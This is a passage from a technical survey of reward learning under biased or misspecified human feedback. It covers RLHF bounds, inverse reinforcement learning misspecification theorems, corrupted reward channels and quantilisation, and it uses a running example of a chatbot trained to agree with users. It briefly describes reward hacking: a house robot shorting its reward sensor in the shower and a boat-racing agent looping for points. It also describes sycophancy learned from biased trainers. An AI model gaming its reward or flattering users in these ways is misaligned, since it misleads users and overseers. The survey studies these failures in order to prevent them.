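One can also compare the trained policy with the base policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses a bound of the same form. If the learned reward always lies between $-B$ and $B$, training changes no probability by more than a factor of $e^{2\beta B}$, however biased the trainers are. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that the KL divergence from the base policy is at most $\beta$ times the gain in expected learned reward. This is because the trained policy maximises the objective, so it must do at least as well as the base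 policy, whose KL penalty is zero. All of these bounds describe the ideal solution, and the paper warns that a real model that trains for too long can overshoot it.

The shortfall in the training objective itself has a smaller bound. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) bounds the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective by a squared reward error. When no error exceeds $d$, this kind of argument gives a shortfall of at most $\beta d^2/2$, or 0.0025 for errors of 0.05 at $\beta = 2$. The error is squared because $\pi_r$ maximises the objective, so a small change in policy has no first-order effect on it. But because the objective includes the KL penalty, the chatbot that loses 0.011 in true reward recovers most of that loss in the objective by staying closer to the base policy, which doesn't benefit its users.

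The basic bounds depend on the largest reward error over every possible reply, so one badly scored reply can make them very large. For the invented quotation that the learned reward overvalued by 10 points, the largest error is still 5 after the best choice of constant, and the bound at $\beta = 2$ is $e^{20}$. This is the right warning, but a developer can't measure the largest error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses average errors instead and splits them into three sources: limited samples, a gap between the learned and target rewards, and a common shortcut in computing the KL penalty. The second source includes an extra error that arises because the trained policy writes different replies from those the reward model learned from, so an average error measured before training can't replace it.

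### Demonstrators who differ slightly from the model

All these bounds start from an error in the reward, but Hong and colleagues start one step earlier, with a person whose demonstrations differ from what the learner expects. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$, such as the value of reaching a goal. A demonstrator with true parameters $\theta^*$ acts according to a policy $\pi^*$, while the learner assumes a different policy $\tilde\pi$, usually a noisily rational one. The learner picks the parameters $\tilde\theta$ under which the recorded actions are most probable. They ask how large the squared error $\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ can get when the KL divergence between $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ is small.

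Theorem 2 shows that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a wheel, an almost correct model of the demonstrator can still lead to a large error. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error is more than half of the largest possible.

The construction of this demonstrator starts with a true reward far from the one the learner will infer. The demonstrator follows the model exactly, except that under this one reward they strongly favour a very narrow band around each recorded action. Because the bands are narrow, they add almost nothing to the divergence, but they make the recorded actions strong evidence for the true reward, and the learner's model leaves this out. In the paper's example, a single recorded action at one end of a scale leads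 the learner to infer a parameter near 1 when the truth is near 0.

The proof depends on choosing the demonstrator after seeing the data. Hong and colleagues require each recorded action to be the demonstrator's most likely one. With continuous actions, this is a weak safeguard against very unlikely datasets, because the bands are so narrow that the demonstrator would hardly ever act inside them.

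Theorem 3 is the reassuring counterpart. If behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with constant $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where the average on the right runs over the states the demonstrator visits, at the true parameters. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the parameters, bends downwards at a rate of at least $c$ everywhere. The plot then has one peak at most. If raising the value of chocolate has begun to make someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't bring vanilla back.

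With unlimited data, the learner finds the parameters $\tilde\theta$ that minimise $D(\theta)$, the average divergence from the demonstrator's policy to the model with parameters $\theta$. Because $D$ has upward curvature of at least $c$, $D(\theta^*)$ exceeds the minimum by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. The minimum can't be negative, so $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le D(\theta^*)$, which proves the theorem.

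This version requires log-concavity only of the assumed model. Hong and colleagues also require it of the demonstrator, which is much harder to check. Their proof is meant to cover finite datasets too, but one step treats an average as a KL divergence even though the actions in that average come from a policy with different parameters, so the version for unlimited data is safer to rely on.

The theorem also applies to comparisons if we treat each choice as an action and let $\theta$ be the reward gap between correcting and agreeing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probability has curvature of magnitude $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the correction. If we know that the gap lies between −1 and 1, $c$ is about 0.197. The divergence between trainers who choose the correction 38% of the time and the 73% the model predicts is 0.27. Theorem 3 then guarantees that the learned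 gap is wrong by at most 1.67 points, and the actual error is 1.5. But if the gap could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, $c$ falls to 0.0066 and the guarantee weakens to 9 points, because when choices are very one-sided, a large error in the gap may change the choice probabilities only slightly.

Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which going up from the centre is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing the demonstrator go up is therefore evidence for either a low value or a high one, so the likelihood has two peaks. A slight error in the model can lead the learner to the wrong peak.

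### False beliefs and short-sightedness

For particular biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence itself. Let $\Delta_P$ be the largest total difference, over states and actions, between the probabilities the demonstrator believes in and the ones the learner assumes. With $|A|$ actions and rewards no larger than $R$,

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{2|A|R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P.$$

If the demonstrator instead discounts at $\gamma^*$ where the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the bound is

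$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{2|A|R}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|.$$

Even small biases give large bounds. With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\Delta_P = 0.01$, which means misplacing half a percentage point of probability, the first bound is 8. A divergence of 8 is large enough for the demonstrator to always take an action that the model expects once in 3,000 times. If the demonstrator's bias is to discount at 0.89 instead of 0.9, the bound is 7.3.

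Much of this bound's size comes from looseness in the proof. The bound doesn't need to depend on the number of actions, because changing every action's value by at most some amount changes the normalising term by no more than that amount. Removing this dependence lowers the bound from 8 to 2. The squared-error argument from penalised training also applies, because the demonstrator's probabilities have the same exponential form, and it lowers the bound to 0.5. This is still larger than the 0.27 gap between biased and accurate trainers, so even the better bound can't rule out a reversal.

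Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than their corollaries. They built three small gridworlds with a goal worth 3 points, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Demonstrators who underestimated that risk headed for the goal when the waypoint was the better choice, and short-sighted ones stopped at the waypoint. The learner assumed the demonstrators were noisily rational and had to infer the value of the goal. As the bias grew, the error in the inferred value grew at most linearly with the divergence.

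They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others were still learning the game. The researchers also collected demonstrations from 10 people and trained one policy to imitate them all. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of this policy into the learner's model, the inferred location became steadily more accurate.

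These tests check Theorem 3's predictions but don't establish that human behavior is log-concave. The learner's task was also easy, since it was given all of the reward except one number.

### When a slight mismatch reverses the reward

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that restriction and allow any reward function. They ask when a learner with the wrong model of the demonstrator still infers a reward whose best policies are exactly those of the true reward. A learner that assumes a noisily rational demonstrator does so if and only if the actual demonstrator takes the best actions more often than any others and takes every action at least occasionally. Trainers who choose the correction only 55% of the time meet this condition. A learner that assumes a perfectly rational demonstrator tolerates no misspecification.

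If the learned reward must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones, the noisily rational model can be wrong only about how noisy people are. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises the work as showing that a wrong behaviour model almost always yields a wrong reward. That summary fits the result about rankings but is too strong for the result about best policies.

Exact agreement is a strict requirement, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow an error of $\epsilon$. Let $f$ be the learner's model of the demonstrators, a function that turns each reward into a policy, and let $g$ be the function that describes their actual behavior. The learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and infers some reward $\hat R$ with $f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$. For the model to be $\epsilon$-robust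 to $g$, every such $\hat R$ must be within $\epsilon$ of $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ can produce every policy $g$ can, and that the inferred reward would be within $\epsilon$ of the truth if demonstrators did behave according to $f$.

The STARC distance measures the error in the learned reward. It is 0 when the learned and true rewards rank policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite order, and close to 0.5 for most pairs of rewards. Unlike squared distance, it is linked to regret. If someone moves from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as high, the true return lost, as a share of the difference in true return between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance always allows a large loss for some pair of policies.

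Theorem 1 describes exactly which biases are harmless. For a model that would recover the full ranking if it were correct, such as the noisily rational one, $\epsilon$-robustness holds if and only if the demonstrator acts as the model predicts for some other reward within $\epsilon$ of the true one. One direction follows from the triangle inequality, because the learner infers that other reward, or one that ranks policies identically, and either is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that a nearby reward explains the expert's behaviour, and shows that the learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as that behaviour allows. Trainers who give agreement a fixed bonus act like accurate trainers with a different reward, so they meet the theorem's condition if the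 bonus is small enough to keep that reward within $\epsilon$ of the true one.

The other theorems are negative:

- No continuous model, including the noisily rational one, is robust to all small changes in the demonstrator's policy, for any $\epsilon$ below 1.
- If the learner has the demonstrator's discount factor wrong by any amount, however small, the usual models are not robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5.
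- The same is true if the learner is wrong about which transition probabilities the demonstrator believes in.

The result about discounting depends on rewards that cancel. Suppose a detour takes two steps, and the reward changes by adding 890 points to the first step and subtracting 1,000 from the second. A demonstrator who discounts at 0.89 behaves as before, since $890 - 0.89 \times 1000 = 0$, but someone who discounts at 0.9 finds the detour 10 points worse. Scaling up both numbers makes this difference arbitrarily large, and swapping their signs makes the detour better instead. The demonstrator behaves the same way under both rewards, although the two rank policies in nearly opposite orders at 0.9. Any reward the learner infers must therefore be a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

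False beliefs can hide a reversal in the same way. Suppose a demonstrator wrongly believes that a floor is slippery and that stepping right will move them right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One possible reward gives 1 point for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs flipped on the left. If the floor were slippery, stepping right would earn an average of 1 point under either reward, so the demonstrator behaves identically under both. On the real floor, going right earns more under the first reward, but going left earns more under the second.

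*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) obtains a stability bound for learners whose model of the world is slightly wrong, but only for some environments. Roughly, taking the same action in two different states must lead to similar places often enough that old errors fade. If the observation distributions of any two states overlap by at least half, their next-state distributions must overlap by more than 60%. A grid where every move succeeds fails this condition because its next-state distributions don't overlap.

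### Why the two analyses differ

The first negative theorem is the easiest place to see what the choice of error measure does. Suppose that correcting the user is better than agreeing by only 0.01 points. Accurate trainers then choose the correction 50.25% of the time. A bias that moves this to 49.75% reverses the learned ranking. Three versions of the correct-or-agree example show how the measures come apart:

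| True gap in favour of correction | Learned gap | Squared error | STARC distance | Agreement at $\beta = 2$, accurate and biased trainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 | 5.5% and 22% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 5.5% and 54% |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 | 29.6% and 30.4% |

In the last row, the trainers reversed the ranking, but this changed almost nothing because the options were almost equally good. In the first row, the STARC distance is zero even though agreement is four times as common as it should be. STARC is designed to ignore the size of the reward gap, which matters under a KL penalty. For a chatbot trained with such a penalty, the bound on probabilities is more informative than either measure.

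Skalse and Abate show that restricting the rewards to a fixed overall size doesn't fix the model. Almost all of that size can consist of potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour, leaving only a small remainder to determine the ranking. Setting a minimum size for the part that affects the ranking would help. If the gap between correcting and agreeing is known to be at least half a point in either direction, trainers' choices have to move from 62% to 38% to turn one possible reward into its opposite.

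The two analyses also consider different sets of rewards. In Hong and colleagues' gridworld, the only unknown is the value of the goal, so the learner can't represent a pair of rewards that cancel along a detour. They also assume that the data identify a single reward, which Skalse and Abate point out is false in most real problems. Skalse and Abate call log-concavity opaque and object, fairly, that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. But under Skalse and Abate's definition, a single pair of strange rewards counts as failure, even if the learner would do well on almost all others. They acknowledge this and suggest that restricting the rewards or using probabilities might weaken the negative results. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best, and the argument about detours no longer applies.

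The theorems are compatible because they apply to different situations. A developer who knows the form of the reward and is unsure only of a few parameters of moderate size can expect small biases to do limited harm, but there is no such guarantee when the developer tries to infer what people want from their behaviour alone, without restricting what that could be.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate note that a learner meant only to imitate doesn't need the demonstrator's true reward. For that case, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the distance between the learned behaviour and the demonstrator's. Misspecification adds to the bound twice the divergence between the demonstrator and a comparison policy that the model can represent, and the sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. But a learner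 that copies a biased demonstrator well will also copy the bias.

### Biases the learner knows about

Hong and colleagues' bound depends on the mismatch between the demonstrator and the learner's model of them, so it is zero even for a very irrational person if the learner models that person correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that such a person can be a better teacher than a rational one. They simulated demonstrators with various biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards. The learner knew the exact bias and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, demonstrations with some degree of the bias led the learner to put more probability on the true reward than rational demonstrations did.

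In a driving simulation, a driver who plans well merges between two cars in the same way whether they care a lot or a little about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by leaving the road. The learner had to infer which of four possible rewards the driver had. Demonstrations from the driver who planned seven steps ahead left it almost as uncertain as before, while those from the driver who planned three steps ahead narrowed the four down to the equivalent of two.

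Chan and colleagues also prove that in some tasks an irrational demonstrator reveals the reward completely while a rational one reveals nothing about it, which is the largest possible difference. Their second proof uses ordinary noisy choice between two actions, where the demonstrator's inconsistent choices reveal how much better one action is than the other.

A learner with the wrong model can lose this advantage. When it treated biased demonstrators as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. But an approximate model was often good enough. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually beat one that assumed noise, and so did a learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. These results are milder than Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors, in which any error can be disastrous. The simulated learner had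 only 64 moderate rewards to choose from, and none involved gaining 890 points on one step and losing 1,000 on the next.

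## Proving that no learner can avoid the harm

In the corridor, COACH reached the goal with the same feedback that trapped another learner, so harm to one learner doesn't prove harm to all. To prove that no learner can avoid the harm, researchers describe two worlds in which trainers give the same feedback but different policies are best. A learner that can't tell the worlds apart behaves the same way in both, so it must do badly in at least one.

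### Two worlds with identical labels

Suppose trainers choose the agreeing reply 73% of the time, and the learner has no way of checking whether the user is right. Two worlds fit these choices:

| | The user is wrong | The user is right |
|---|---|---|
| True reward for agreeing | 0 | 1 |
| True reward for correcting | 1 | 0 |
| Trainers | Biased, with a bonus of 2 for agreement | Accurate |
| Trainers' choices for agreement | 73% | 73% |

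Let $q$ be the probability that the trained chatbot agrees, averaged over the labels it might receive. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so $q$ is the same in both. The regret is $q$ if the user is wrong and $1-q$ if the user is right. The two regrets add up to 1, so the regret is at least one half in at least one world.

The bound holds however many comparisons the learner sees. It also holds for any network size or algorithm, because the proof makes no assumption about how the learner works. The bound cannot be raised, because a chatbot that agrees at random half the time has a regret of exactly one half in both worlds.

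The unavoidable harm is slightly smaller with the original biased trainers, who chose agreement 62% of the time. Accurate trainers would make the same choices if agreeing were half a point better, so a learner that agrees with probability $q$ has regret $q$ if the trainers are biased and $0.5(1-q)$ if they are accurate. The learner minimizes its worst-case regret by agreeing a third of the time, which gives a regret of one third in both worlds.

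These are worst-case results. A developer who is 90% sure that the trainers are accurate can let the chatbot always agree and expect a regret of 0.1. But the labels can't justify that 90%, and the regret is 1 if the trainers are inaccurate.

### Mirroring the reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument to learners that act over many steps. Each state $s$ has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the learner observes $C_s(R(s))$, where the corruption function $C_s$ can differ from state to state. This covers misjudgements by trainers as well as faulty sensors. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

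The No Free Lunch theorem in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" shows that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

To prove it, take any world and turn its true rewards upside down, so that $R^-(s) = 1 - R(s)$. Then adjust the corruption to compensate, with $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The observed reward is unchanged:

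$$C^-_s(R^-(s)) = C_s\big(1-(1-R(s))\big) = C_s(R(s)).$$

The learner therefore acts identically in both worlds. If its expected true return over $t$ steps, without discounting, is $G$ in the original world, it is $t - G$ in the mirrored one. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest returns possible in the original world. The highest return possible in the mirrored world is then $t - m$, and the two regrets are

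$$M - G \quad\text{and}\quad (t-m)-(t-G) = G - m.$$

Their sum is $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. Choosing the original world with the largest $M - m$ completes the proof.

The robot might become suspicious of the shower and bake cakes instead. But nothing it observes rules out a world in which the score for cakes is false and the shower really is good.

With many states, the worst case is worse than the theorem guarantees. A learner that can move freely among 100 states spends at most 1% of its time in at least one of them. In some world, that state has a true reward of 1, all the others have 0, and corruption hides the difference. The learner then loses at least 0.99 per step on average, and picking states at random would have done as well.

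Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because it allows observed rewards to have no connection to the true ones. It is useful because it shows that any guarantee must rest on some assumption about the errors. The upper bounds in the previous section assumed that the error was small everywhere. Everitt and colleagues reject that assumption because all their examples violate it. In a boat-racing game, for instance, a learner got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

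### A few corrupt states

They assume instead that only a few states are corrupt. They also assume the environment is easy. The learner can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common, with at least half the states worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on.

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible world and updates these probabilities as it observes rewards. Everitt and colleagues consider one that maximises the observed reward and a more careful one that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true rewards. They prove that both can miss almost all the true reward they could have earned, even when as few as two states can be corrupt.

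Suppose there are 100 states with observed rewards from 0.01 to 1. After visiting them all, the careful learner settles in the state it considers best. Now suppose that state's true reward is 0.01, and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt, and every observation is the same as before, so the learner stays where it is and gets 0.99 less reward per step than it would in the best state.

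The careful learner has already assigned this world a low probability. If its initial probabilities were sound, losses this large would be rare. But a learner that searches for high scores will tend to find the states that trainers overrate, so the errors in biased feedback are not independent of the learner's choices.

### Preferences and irrationality

Demonstrations create the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases. Suppose a trainer always writes replies that agree with the user. At least three explanations fit:

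| What the trainer wants | How the trainer chooses |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Always takes the best option |
| Correction | Always takes the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Agrees whatever the rewards are |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour. Their one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because such a planner can produce the person's behaviour in all of them. Everitt and colleagues' theorem implies that a learner trying to serve this person may have half the largest possible regret.

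Some useless explanations of a person's behaviour are always nearly as simple as the simplest one, so a preference for simplicity barely counts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward turns any such program into a program for the behaviour itself. A few more instructions turn that into a useless explanation, such as a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.

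It also takes only a few instructions to reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, so a person's true preferences and their exact opposite are about equally simple. This argument requires a programming language in which such operations are short, because one could invent a language that encodes the right explanation as a single character.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time doesn't rule out the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner runs about as fast as the behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would rule out the explanations above, but not a mixture that uses one useless explanation in some states and another in the rest.

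The proofs don't establish whether the right explanation is also among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, because human biases take so much detail to describe. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

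This is the weakest part of the argument. Any program that reproduces human behaviour has to be complex, and the shortest one might work by representing people's real preferences and biases. A similar argument would apply to physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

But the comparison with physics is limited, because a strange division between laws and starting conditions can still predict events correctly, whereas a learner that divides a person wrongly into planner and reward will pursue the wrong goal. The reversed explanation also remains, whether or not the conjecture is true. If each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, an explanation ten bits shorter than its opposite is about 1,000 times as probable. Which of the two is shorter may depend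 on the programming language, and no observation of the person's behaviour could correct the choice.

### What to assume about people

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. The task is to find a few such assumptions to build into a learner.

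Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student is merely short-sighted might infer that they enjoy writing late at night.

They first assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, so that the learner can't invent a new bias to explain each one. A person who always chooses the worst option still meets this condition, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. For the chatbot, a developer could ask trainers about claims already known to be false. If the trainers chose agreement 73% of the time, where accurate trainers would choose it 27% of the time, the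 developer could infer their bonus of 2. The developer would then have to assume that the bonus is the same on other questions.

Shah and colleagues got mixed results with simulated demonstrators. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but they represented the planner with a neural network, and its inaccuracies outweighed the method's gains. Better networks might change this, but Skalse and Abate doubt that a model of human behaviour can ever be completely right, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

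*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, which reveals less about the person's reward. The person is still learning the task, but their average regret shrinks to zero. This rules out someone who always chooses the worst option. It reveals which action the person prefers in each state but generally not how strongly, and that strength matters for a chatbot trained with a KL penalty. If the person instead follows the exponential choice formula, the paper bounds the error in the inferred reward, and the bound depends on how often the person visits each state.

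Knowing how someone thinks can also show what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but we could tell which she wants if we knew her reasoning. To learn a human trainer's reasoning this way, someone would have to know what the activity in the trainer's brain represents.

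A known bias can also help the learner, as it did with the short-sighted driver. In another example from Chan and colleagues, a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two prizes they prefer. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the prize they prefer, so a learner that models the optimism can infer which prize that is.

### When the worlds differ slightly

If trainers' answers differ even slightly between the worlds, enough data will distinguish them. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probability distributions of all the data in each world. For any method of guessing the world from the data,

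$$P(\text{wrong guess}) + Q(\text{wrong guess}) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}.$$

If both worlds are equally likely at the start, the chance of guessing wrong is half this sum, so it is at least $\frac14 e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$. This is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality in the form given in *Information-theoretic lower bounds* (Koehler, 2026).

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof. The best method guesses whichever world makes the data $x$ more probable, so its two error probabilities add up to $\sum_x \min(P(x),Q(x))$. The corresponding sum of maximums is at most 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

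$$\Big(\sum_x \sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}\Big)^2 \le \sum_x \min(P(x),Q(x)) \cdot \sum_x \max(P(x),Q(x)) \le 2\sum_x \min(P(x),Q(x)).$$

Jensen's inequality, applied to the logarithm, shows that the left-hand side is at least $e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$. Dividing by 2 gives the result.

For example, suppose the learner knows that trainers choose agreement 62% of the time if the user is wrong and 73% if the user is right. The KL divergence between the two cases is then about 0.029 per comparison, and it adds up over independent comparisons. With 10 comparisons, the chance of a wrong guess is at least 19%, and with 100 it is at least 1.4%. A wrong guess loses one point of true reward, so these are also lower bounds on the average regret.

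The bound can be loose. With 100 comparisons, the best method's true error rate would be about 12%. When the worlds are identical, the formula gives 1/4, but the true chance of a wrong guess is 1/2. Canonne also proves a sharper version, $\frac12\big(1-\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}\big)$, which gives 1/2 in that case.

More data helps here only because the learner is given both percentages. If the trainers' bonus could have any value, a bonus of 2 would produce 73% when the user is wrong, and the worst-case regret would again be at least one half.

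Koehler also calculates the regret that limited data makes unavoidable, even without bias, for a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which is better by $\epsilon$. The learner can easily detect the difference when $\epsilon$ is large, and each wrong choice adds little regret when it is small. In the hardest case, $\epsilon$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ rounds, and total regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

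*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) isolates the regret due to bias by limiting the trainers' total deviation over $T$ rounds to $\omega$. In one world, accurate trainers would prefer the first option to a fixed reference with probability $\frac12 + \Delta$, and the second with probability $\frac12$. In the other world, these probabilities are swapped. The actual trainers flip fair coins in both worlds, so the learner can't tell which one it is in. The trainers deviate by $\Delta$ only in rounds when the learner picks the better option, so setting $\Delta = \omega/T$ keeps them within the limit. In at least one of the worlds, the learner makes at least $T/2$ wrong choices on average. Each adds $\Delta$ to its regret, for a total of at least $\omega/2$. With a limit of 50 over 1,000 rounds, the regret is at least 25. The bound still holds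 with more trainers if they all flip coins.

### Assumptions that separate the worlds

In Everitt and colleagues' mirrored world, every true reward is reversed. A developer can rule this world out by ensuring that rewards are correct in some states, such as the lab where engineers built the robot, because reversing the true rewards there would change what the robot observes. But an ordinary reinforcement learner finds out a state's reward only by visiting it, so the robot learns nothing about the shower from correct rewards in the lab.

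The robot could avoid this by asking someone in the kitchen whether showering is good. Suppose feedback is false in at most $k$ places. Everitt and colleagues prove that the robot can learn a state's true reward if it gets feedback about that state from a trusted place or from more than $2k$ places. With more than $2k$ reports, the correct ones outnumber the false ones, so the robot can follow the majority. In a mirrored world, most of the reports would have to be false, which the limit doesn't allow. If the robot can learn every state's reward this way, its average regret per step shrinks to zero.

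This works well for a sensor that fails only in the shower, but a person has the same misconception in the kitchen and in the lab. Everitt and colleagues accept that human errors probably require different assumptions. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to ask different trainers. If at most two could share the user's misconception and the rest always answered correctly, five trainers would be enough. The limit of two is hard to justify, because a misconception common among users may be common among trainers too.

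A learner that can't get feedback from elsewhere can still protect itself by choosing at random among good options, a method called quantilisation. It picks a state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. In the easy environment with $n$ states, at least $(1-\delta)n$ states meet this standard. If at most $k$ of all the states are corrupt, the learner's average true reward per step is at least

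$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{k}{(1-\delta)\,n}\right).$$

The best choice of $\delta$ is $1-\sqrt{k/n}$, and the regret per step is then at most $1-(1-\sqrt{k/n})^2$. With two corrupt states out of 100, this bound is 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the Bayesian learners. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, it is about 0.06. The Bayesian learners do so badly because they settle on a single state, so corrupting that state is enough to make them fail. If a learner instead picks at random from at least 14 states, two corrupt states can't spoil most of its choices.

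Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and up to four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9. With four goals, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged a true reward of 0.009 per step, while quantilisation averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on $\delta$. With one goal, quantilisation averaged only 0.05 to 0.38. Results varied widely between runs because a learner that happens to pick the corrupt square stays there.

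Random choice therefore helps only when good options greatly outnumber overrated ones. The correct-or-agree example has two replies, and choosing between them at random gives a regret of one half, which equals the lower bound. Adding more replies won't help if trainers overrate every reply that agrees with the user, because those replies could make up most of the high-scoring group.

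## Bias that builds up over training and across many trainers

Developers often keep collecting comparisons while a learner trains, so biased trainers can do harm in every round. Proofs about this setting add up the regret of all the policies the learner uses during training. The learner is improving if this total grows more and more slowly, but it keeps making the same mistakes if the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

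### A budget for bias

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* studies a learner that trains for $K$ episodes with $M$ trainers. In each episode the learner produces one run with its current policy and one with a fixed reference policy, and every trainer says which run is better. Let $p_k^*$ be the probability that an ideal trainer would prefer the learner's run in episode $k$, and $p_k^m$ the probability that trainer $m$ prefers it. The paper limits each trainer's total deviation to a budget $\omega$:

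$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k^m - p_k^*| \le \omega.$$

It measures regret in the same units. A policy's score is the probability that an ideal trainer would prefer its run to the reference run, and an episode's regret is how far this score falls below the best policy's. Total regret can't exceed $K$.

If the learner already knows how its environment responds to its actions, the paper's algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$, ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for the number of features in the reward. The paper also proves that no learner can guarantee regret of lower order than the larger of $\sqrt{K/M}$ and $\omega$. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the two bounds match apart from the omitted factors.

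The $\omega$ in the lower bound comes from the two worlds in which trainers flip coins. The $\sqrt{K/M}$ term is the regret that limited data makes unavoidable even with ideal trainers. With one trainer, this regret grows as $\sqrt{K}$. Getting $M$ independent answers per episode divides it by $\sqrt{M}$, because the learner can then detect a gap $\sqrt{M}$ times smaller.

With 10,000 episodes, 4 trainers and a budget of 100, the upper bound is about $50 + 100 = 150$. A learner that doesn't know its environment has additional regret of order $\sqrt{K}$. Extra trainers can't reduce this regret because they all judge the same run, so the learner still sees how the environment responds only once per episode. A chatbot that gives a single reply doesn't have this additional regret, because it has no environment responses to learn.

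### The cost of ignoring the bias

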